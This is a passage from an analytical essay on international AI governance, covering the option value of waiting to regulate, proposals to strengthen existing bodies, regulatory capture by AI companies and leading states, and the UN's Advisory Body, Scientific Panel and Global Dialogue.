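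The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but disagrees that its dangers are normal. He argues that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products. The pair answer that advocates of such powers should say where the powers would end, because otherwise demands for them will grow with each new model. A legal scholar points out in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

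### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A small example with invented numbers shows when it outweighs what is lost by delaying.

Suppose that an institution costs 1 unit to build, and that building it now costs 1 more in design errors, because its founders do not yet understand the technology. There is a probability of 0.2 that AI poses a danger which, if nobody governs it, will cost 20. Acting now costs 2 whether or not the danger is real. A state that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the state builds a sound institution in time with probability *q* and pays 1, or fails to and pays 20. The average cost of waiting is therefore

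0.2 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 20] = 4 − 3.8*q*.

Waiting is much better if *q* is 0.9, when the loss from waiting is 0.58, but the state should act now if *q* is 0.3, when that loss is 2.86. The two choices have equal losses when *q* is about 0.53.

So two people can agree on how likely and how harmful the danger is, and on how badly an early institution would be designed, and still disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on *q*, the chance that states will recognise the danger and build something sound before the harm occurs. They can ignore *q* only if they put the danger's probability below 0.1, since the expected loss from waiting is then less than 2 even if no institution is ever built. The example favours acting now by assuming that an early institution always works. If it failed against one danger in five, the expected loss from acting now would be 2.8, and the break-even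 value of *q* would fall to about 0.32.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 0.2. They argue that nobody can justify such a probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate it from, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to using the calculation as a forecast. But a government that waits is still relying on being able to act in time, whether or not it estimates the probability.

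Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI progress implies that *q* is fairly high. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarise one from May 2025 as arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If so, governments should have some warning. But their description of the US government implies a lower *q*. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the government bad at all of these. In May 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. If the government cannot adopt widely supported measures, it may not be able to adopt contentious ones quickly.

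A crisis might speed things up, and Chesterman believes that major change in global institutions requires one. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But each came too late for the disaster that prompted it, so it would count as a failure in the example. If Chesterman is right, *q* is low for the first disaster, and founding an agency early is also unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with the article in which he and Hall urged governments not to wait for a crisis.

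### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose a middle course between waiting and building new institutions, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but spend freely on the capacity to regulate well later. They would require information from developers, hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, and write rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs.

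In the example, this means trying to raise *q* while avoiding early design errors. If preparations costing 0.3 raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.8, the total cost would be 1.26, less than that of acting now and less than half that of simply waiting. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why someone could reject both an early agency with strong powers and a policy of doing nothing.

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with libertarians who would leave AI to the market. They think over-regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But they note that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will eventually regulate it, and unprepared governments are likely to do it harshly or badly.

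The burden on companies could be very light. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. A weakness of preparing through administrative measures is that the next government can undo them, and *q* then falls again. A permanent institution with its own legal basis would be harder to undo, even if it worked badly.

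Winter and Bullock write mostly about national governments, and they think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development is unrealistic in the near future. But they want to start early for much the same reason as people who favor building institutions before advanced AI arrives. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years.

### Strengthening the bodies that exist

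One objection, largely unrelated to timing, is that AI does not need a single new central body. According to *International AI Institutions*, many international lawyers hold that existing law already covers AI because its principles apply to any technology. States took this approach to submarine warfare and cyberwar, with mixed success. Other scholars would adapt existing organisations, for instance by giving the G20 a committee to coordinate AI governance.

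Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, defend the regime complex at more length. They call the present one weak because its bodies mostly work separately and sometimes contradict each other. A strong one would keep these bodies but have them align their goals, share information, agree on who does what and settle their conflicts. States could still create new institutions to fill gaps, but Roberts and colleagues would generally give this lower priority.

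They think a central body would fail for two reasons. First, no government stands above states to enforce their promises, and states have little trust in each other because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. Second, international organisations already work badly. They have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for, and their mandates overlap. A new organisation would face the same rivalry between states and add to the overlap.

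Roberts and colleagues are particularly doubtful about an "IAEA for AI". They argue that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no physical bottleneck for inspectors to watch. This seems overstated for frontier AI, at least for now, since developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models. Their point about scope is harder to answer. Nuclear inspectors have a fairly well-defined job, whereas AI raises loosely connected problems in almost every sector, and people disagree about which of them count as harms. An agency covering all these problems would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing.

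The IAEA's history gives some support to each side. States founded the agency in 1957, but it gained substantive powers only after they concluded the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968. An AI agency might likewise be weak for a decade. But when states agreed on the treaty, they already had an agency to carry out the inspections.

Roberts and colleagues offer climate policy as a better model. Governments spent decades seeking a single global deal. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed, they put more weight on action by local governments and companies, with the IPCC supplying the evidence. Roberts and colleagues admit that states compete harder over AI, and that both governments and companies have broken their climate pledges. Chesterman uses the same case as a warning, because action on climate change is still difficult even though the problem moves slowly and scientists largely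 agree about it.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the OECD could supply expert guidance as a stopgap and use measures and rankings to put pressure on governments that lag. Some states would distrust an organisation of mostly rich countries, so the more representative G20 could commission particular projects from the OECD, as the G20 has done on international tax.

Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to the UN in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He wrote it as the Advisory Body prepared for its first meeting. He describes three problems that have little in common: autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition threatens civil liberties, and poor countries need help to develop AI at all. He doubts that one agency could handle all three, and expects its members to agree even less on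 a broad mandate than on narrow questions.

Nabil would instead have existing UN agencies start AI projects in their own fields. Expert working groups would find where the UN has an advantage, and agencies would offer voluntary frameworks and advice, especially to governments with few experts of their own. The agencies would begin with civilian uses, on which states disagree less, and build skill and reputation there. Nabil accepts that states may need new institutions later. The plan could well help a government writing its first AI policy, but it is much less clear which existing agency would deal with an AI that had escaped human control.

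Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who co-wrote *International AI Institutions*, gives the regime complex its fullest treatment in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). As Chesterman describes the book, Maas looks at AI governance through three lenses:

- Sociotechnical change helps regulators direct their limited attention to the technologies that disrupt society most, and decide whether to regulate developers or users.
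- Governance disruption concerns the ways in which AI changes law and institutions themselves. Chesterman gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel.
- Regime complexity draws attention to how overlapping bodies affect one another, and to the chance that they will experiment and learn from each other's results.

Maas wants governance soon, because "we may not have many future chances" to get it right. He gives readers ways to judge whether any arrangement is effective, resilient and coherent, but he offers no blueprint and declines to say what values an AI regime should serve, since these may change. He is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, most of which have both good and bad uses, and would have regulators focus on what systems can do.

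### Gaps, and who would fill them

Those who want a new agency can accept most of this and still object that a regime complex has gaps, lets states and companies choose the forum that suits them, and leaves nobody responsible for the worst risks. Roberts and colleagues themselves provide some of the evidence. At least four international bodies write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose among them. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement it, and the rest faced no consequences.

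Existing rules on incident reporting leave gaps. The AI Act requires developers to report some serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which examines this duty in light of the Hugging Face attack, finds that it has important limits. LawAI urges regulators to interpret the Act by its purpose so that similar incidents do not go unreported. It also points to an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. EU regulators can share such reports with their American counterparts, but a country outside both jurisdictions would presumably have to rely on goodwill to receive them.

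A small agency that only collected incident reports and evidence about frontier AI would answer this complaint. Roberts and colleagues could accept it as filling a gap, though they would still worry that it might become one more forum among many. An agency with power to license or halt AI development would be different, and no amount of coordination among existing bodies would produce one.

In his review of Maas's book, Chesterman asks who would do this work. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" in its 600 pages, but no mention of an architect. He argues that Maas explains why "we" need global governance of AI, but not why those who hold power would create it. States and the leading companies hold different kinds of power, and neither may have much incentive to use it for a common end. Chesterman criticizes Maas for treating companies mainly as participants in state-run institutions and barely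 discussing the shift of power from public to private hands. He also finds the book's reading of the regime complex too hopeful at a time when international law has so little legitimacy. Maas would let small groups of like-minded states settle norms first, but Chesterman doubts that everyone else has time for this.

The criticism also applies to writers other than Maas. Narayanan and Kapoor address "policymakers" but describe them as hardly able to act, and Roberts and colleagues rely on coordination among bodies that have so far mostly worked separately. Chesterman and Hall name some founders for their proposed agency, but include neither of the two leading AI powers.

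## The case that early institutions would serve their founders

Some people distrust early AI institutions because they expect whoever designs one to make it serve their own interests. They may suspect the leading companies, the leading states, the institution's own officials, or even everyone alive today, who could bind later generations to their own values.

Founding an institution early could make this worse. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when lawmakers rush to protect the public from AI, they may expose the public to regulatory capture. Officials probably depend most on the industry's advice at the start, when few outsiders understand the systems. So companies may have the most influence over the controls during the same period when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

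Uncertainty about their future position would make it somewhat harder for founders to write rules that favor themselves, but a company that already leads the field knows fairly well which rules would help it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. A government can compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from this power: subsidies, limits on new rivals, action against substitute products, and fixed prices.

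An industry will often prefer limits on its rivals to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies seeking a share of it. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

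Voters allow this because each of them loses little and has no reason to study the subject, while the companies have a lot at stake. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a small, compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one. The public has the same disadvantage against AI companies.

Scholars now closely associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, though it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to another ProMarket article, Stigler overstated his case when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

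Stigler's own evidence is less one-sided than his thesis. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Farmers and railways were pursuing private interests, but the condition of the roads is a good public reason for a weight limit.

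Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how private interests and public reasons can work together. Yandle was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, according to his *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The name comes from laws that restrict the sale of alcohol. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally and wanted less competition, as Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public case that the bootleggers could not have made themselves. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses.

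Stigler argued that a rule's supporters mostly want to profit from it, whereas in Yandle's theory many of them can be sincere and even right. Yandle's theory fits AI better because some of the people calling for oversight are researchers with nothing to sell.

### Licences for AI companies

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of a leading AI company, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Licensing is the kind of control over new rivals that Stigler described.

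The following month Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's theory to the debate in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

But Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he also stood to gain from the argument he made. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* is named after this tactic, in which an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make such accusations when it suits them. They cite Andreessen and the Senate hearing as examples.

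It is unclear how much a licensing requirement would have helped OpenAI. The post it published within days of the hearing exempted projects below a threshold, so most start-ups would not have needed a licence. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most rivals out. A licensing requirement could still hurt a company that had just enough money to compete. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman of rules that may do good overall and still favour large companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a small innovator relatively more than an established manufacturer, and many smaller American banks closed under the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010.

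Companies behaved differently when lawmakers had a specific text to consider. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. One interviewee said that 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

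This fits Chesterman's remark that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal in practice, but not the idea that they mainly want rules their rivals cannot afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. Its greater concern is that universities, hospitals, lawyers, banks and media companies, which may all lose business to AI, might each press a central regulator to keep AI out of their field. Stigler gave the similar example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine.

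Companies can also gain from a weak rule that arrives before a strict one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want the law to require what it already does. The company would then avoid further compliance spending, while its competitors would have to meet the same standard. Developers have published their own safety policies and made voluntary commitments at the White House, and another interviewee thought these essentially set the agenda for regulation. This may be the strongest reason to worry about companies when an institution is founded early, because it will need initial rules and the companies have already drafted some.

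AI companies and their investors also have money to spend on politics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to spend in favour of light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. AI companies and their investors were therefore funding both sides, so anyone judging by funding alone would have to suspect both.

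### What policy experts have observed

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024 to study how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worked in universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two had worked for Congress. As far as the researchers knew, none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. These are the channels the experts most often identified as important.

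| Channel | What companies do | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release mainly favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
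| Media capture | Pay for content, host media events or befriend journalists | 7 |

Experts said in only four interviews that donations and gifts were important at the time, and in one that deliberate delay of official procedures was. Much of the influence they described was therefore hard to see. A company that persuades officials to think of AI mainly as a race with China may not need to lobby against particular clauses.

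Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. One of them said companies were not yet trying to do this because they still had to make AI a commercial success. AI products now sell widely, so that reason is out of date.

The study gives little support to the suspicion that founders will design an institution to suit themselves. Wei and colleagues asked experts about capture through the content of rules, their enforcement and the structure of governance, and none thought companies were then seeking it through structure. But hardly any AI regulators existed, so there was little structure to capture.

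The method has limits, most of which Wei and colleagues state. They did not choose the experts at random. They asked only about harmful influence and only about the United States, and they warn that capture in international institutions may look quite different. They showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. They counted the interviews in which experts identified a channel as important, but a rarely mentioned channel might still have decided an important rule.

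Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues advise against saying so. But two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) described AI companies' control over regulation and public debate as a significant threat to the rule of law, and in their subtitle they accused governments of complicity.

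### States that lead and states left out

A leading state can use an institution to make a temporary advantage permanent. Five countries gave themselves permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945, and nobody can amend the UN Charter without the consent of all five. Moscow suspected a similar motive in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Yandle also applied his theory to countries. According to a reference article also titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he and a co-author, Buck, argued that environmental groups gave moral support to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change while some companies and nations sought an economic advantage over their rivals.

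Most countries have good reason to wonder who would benefit from rules on AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives these figures for 2025.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

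Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models. Several steps in the supply chain depend even more heavily on one company, including ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and Nvidia for designing them. The figures for computing power cover only clusters that researchers know about, but secret clusters would have to be enormous to change those figures much. The panel lists regulatory capture among its concerns.

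A limit on new systems could therefore have unequal effects. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, a country without a leading model could not train one while the agreement lasted. American and Chinese companies, which developed almost all leading models, could keep using theirs, although they would also have to stop training new ones.

Few countries have had much say in AI governance so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations' Advisory Body, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and found that 118 countries, about 61 per cent of UN members, were party to none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the group of Western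 European and other states. The UN warned in a press release that most people risked having AI's effects imposed on them without any say.

The choice of initiatives makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Only the seven G7 members belonged to all seven initiatives, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The sample also left out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which many of the 118 countries took part. But not all of the 118 had little interest in AI. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has published draft slides that place nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

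The Global Dialogue in Geneva included all 193 UN members. Mohamed Al Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, used the meeting to call for African states to have a greater role in designing the rules. According to GDN Online, he said Africa has fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7 leaders met at Évian the same summer and gave the heads of frontier AI companies seats at their table.

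Even a forum open to every state may not satisfy the critics. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's plans would strengthen the AI concentration its experts warn about. The UN panel says that countries which rely on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

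There are two reasons to doubt that an institution would mainly serve the leading states. The first is that if an institution were a good way to preserve the American lead, the US government should want one, yet President Trump has rejected international governance of AI. He might accept a body that the United States designed, which would partly confirm the suspicion that institutions serve their founders. The second is Stigler's finding that small companies have more influence over political decisions than over an unregulated market. When the US government gave out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 per cent. Small states might similarly have more influence in an institution where they can vote than they would if a few companies made the decisions.

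### Officials and their budgets

Officials may want an institution to grow because growth brings them staff, money and promotion. The economist William Niskanen built a theory of bureaucracy on this assumption in 1971. In his article of the same year, Stigler blamed delays in regulation partly on officials' concern for their own survival. He cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state, because of the cost and delay of federal reviews.

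The UN's proposals lend this suspicion some support. The Advisory Body, which the Secretary-General created, found gaps in AI governance and made seven recommendations to fill them. Six were for a new panel, forum, exchange, network, fund or office, and the office would sit in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General. The Scientific Panel then started its own work from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks on this scale. Chesterman, who now calls for an international AI agency, discloses that he was the Advisory Body's principal researcher.

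None of this is strong evidence of self-interest. People who believe in international institutions are more likely to work for them, and would recommend them even if they had nothing to gain. The members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, and they described the office they wanted as "light" and "agile". States also control the money, and Chesterman writes that at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 they had no appetite for an ambitious institution and even less money for one. At least for now, an international AI body seems more likely to be understaffed than overstaffed.

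Officials who want a larger mandate may also disagree with companies that want weak rules. That would give some protection against regulatory capture, but not if the regulator's budget depended on the companies' goodwill.

### Values for later generations

If founders write their own values into an institution and make it hard to amend, later generations, who had no say in founding it, will have to live with those values or struggle to change them. An institution that inspects AI has to decide what counts as harm, so its founders cannot leave values out as Maas does in his book.

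AI could make the problem worse than it was for earlier institutions. A constitution depends on judges and officials, and each new generation of them can interpret its words differently. If founders instead required AI systems to follow fixed principles, those systems might keep applying them as the founders intended. This is speculation, since no AI institution has lasted long enough to provide an example.

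Leaving the matter to companies does not keep values open either, because they already choose the training data and the safeguards. The panel notes that AI developers build and test their models in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and warns that this may make knowledge and culture more uniform. An institution that only delayed a dangerous system would leave later generations more choice than one that approved a system nobody could withdraw. The danger of fixed values is therefore a better argument against detailed, permanent rules than against founding an institution.

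### Telling capture from ordinary influence

A rule may be good even if its supporters would profit from it. The Baptists may be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from restrictions on its sale. Laws requiring safety trials benefit drug companies that can afford the trials, but they also protect patients from dangerous drugs. Self-interested support is a reason to check a rule carefully, especially the details that determine who pays for it.

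Anyone who opposes every institution because its founders might gain should also consider who gains from having none. The panel reports that frontier companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the results those companies choose to share. Without independent assessment, it says, the public largely depends on developers' goodwill. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

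Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. By this definition, lawmakers who write a bad rule without any help from companies have made a mistake but have not been captured. Nor is it capture when a company persuades them to write a good rule. Some industry influence is useful, because companies know things about their systems that regulators need to know.

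The EU AI Act shows how hard it can be to establish both that lobbying changed a rule and that the change left people less safe. As OpenAI had wanted, the final Act did not class all general-purpose models as high-risk. But lawmakers may have had their own reasons, since people use the same model for harmless and dangerous work. They also added separate duties for such models. To demonstrate capture, a researcher would need drafts from before and after the lobbying, a record of who proposed each change, and evidence that the change left people less safe. If a company had a compute threshold raised, for example, researchers could test models just below the new threshold to see whether they were dangerous enough to need the duties they avoided.

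When a rule burdens small rivals, researchers could check whether a rule that was cheaper to comply with would have protected the public equally well. If the large companies argued against such a rule, that would be a strong sign of capture. Researchers could also compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private meetings. Where several governments have regulated the same thing, researchers could copy Stigler's study of trucks and see whether the rules vary with the strength of local companies or with the size of the danger.

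People also disagree about what the public interest is. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. A claim of capture is therefore most convincing when a company's influence has weakened protection against a harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent, and much less convincing when the complaint is that lawmakers preferred innovation to fairness, or the reverse.

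Researchers studying a single new international institution would have nothing similar to compare it with, so they would have to rely mainly on the records of its founding. Wei and colleagues used anonymous interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. If the founders of an AI institution also negotiate in private and keep few drafts, outsiders may never learn whose interests shaped its rules.

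## What the United Nations has proposed and states have accepted

The United Nations has published several drafts of the resolution that set up its AI bodies, the expert advice that preceded it, and many of the speeches that followed. Readers can compare what advisers and officials proposed with what governments adopted, but the drafts don't show which government asked for a change. In 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, liked the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. By late 2026 states had created a panel of scientists with no regulatory power and a forum that meets for up to two days a year.

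### From an agency to an advisory body

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI suggested something like an IAEA for superintelligence, Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. In July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. At the debate, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models, though these do very different jobs. China supported a central coordinating role for the UN, while Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

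Guterres, who could not found an agency, convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. According to the United Nations, he chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, out of over 2,000 nominations. A week later he told the AI summit at Bletchley Park that more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed and often overlapped. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports that he saw broad agreement on principles such as transparency and the ability to shut down an AI application, but thought global oversight was needed to prevent gaps and incoherence.

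The Body's terms of reference, printed with its final report, allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. The Body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An agency with power over companies would have been hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

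The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. It had held 18 expert sessions on particular subjects and received more than 250 written submissions. The report represents a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point. It recommended:

- an international scientific panel, to publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests, and extra reports on new risks;
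- a policy dialogue, where governments, companies and others would meet twice a year;
- a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards for AI and look for gaps;
- a capacity development network, to link training centres and give officials and researchers access to expertise, computing power and data;
- a global fund, to help countries that could not otherwise afford these things;
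- a global data framework, to set common standards for the origin and use of training data;
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other projects and advise the Secretary-General.

The Body said it had not recommended an agency because its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. It also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

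The Body also doubted the nuclear analogy. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and states control much of the infrastructure, whereas AI has far more uses and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

These arguments are mostly about what states would accept and what inspectors could find. The Body did list possible functions for an agency, including setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses. It also conceded that if states waited for a threat to emerge, their response might come too late, which is the main argument for building institutions first.

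The Body tried to resolve this tension by naming three developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Meanwhile, it wanted experts to keep watch and suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. But the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI is a vague trigger, and some researchers would say it already existed in 2024. Member states, including those that don't much want an agency, would still decide whether to begin formal negotiations.

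### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Three days after the report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to establish a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance, the first two items on the Advisory Body's list. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". States took another eleven months to agree on what the two bodies would do, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the negotiations.

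The final text is less ambitious than the first draft, of 19 March 2025. The draft promised "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field" (quoted in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), while the final text provides for one annual summary report, with thematic briefs as the Panel thinks necessary. The draft also listed AI's "capabilities" among the Panel's subjects, and the final text omits the word. The omission has mattered little so far, since the Panel's first report covered advances in AI and where they might lead.

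The Oxford group had also suggested an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, but states did not adopt this. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas the Assembly only hears from the Panel's co-chairs and gives its views. The Panel can therefore write more freely than the IPCC, but governments may find it easier to ignore a text they did not approve.

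Negotiators also tightened the exclusion of military AI. An early version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only recalled that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. The next draft stated that the resolution did not cover the development or use of military AI. By 17 July, the text also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and this wording remained.

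The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record. The table compares the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) with the Advisory Body's recommendations.

| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's regular reports | One a year, plus quarterly digests | One a year |
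| Other reports | Ad hoc reports on new risks and gaps in governance | Thematic briefs |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | States share them voluntarily at the Dialogue | Not mentioned |
| Staff | A new AI office in the Secretariat | Existing UN staff and resources, with voluntary contributions |

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They may synthesise and analyse existing research, but the resolution gives them no right to information from companies or governments and no mandate to test models themselves. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so they can describe what different policies would do but not tell governments which to choose.

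The Dialogue has even less power. Governments, companies and others use it to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned on subjects including safety, human rights and open-source models. The two co-chairs then write a summary, so governments do not have to negotiate a text that commits them to anything. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These understandings are the closest the resolution comes to rule-making, and they will only feed into a later review.

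Both bodies could also be temporary. The Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

Guterres called the Panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine" when he launched the Dialogue in New York that September. The Panel's warnings will probably come late, because it summarises existing research once a year and a company can discover a dangerous capability months before outsiders publish anything about it. The thematic briefs help somewhat, since the Panel can issue them between annual reports.

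### The report on artificial general intelligence

While states negotiated the resolution, other experts thought the Assembly's existing work on AI neglected artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2024 the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and two partner organisations sent the incoming President of the General Assembly an open letter asking for a special session on AGI. The letter had 230 signatories, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024).

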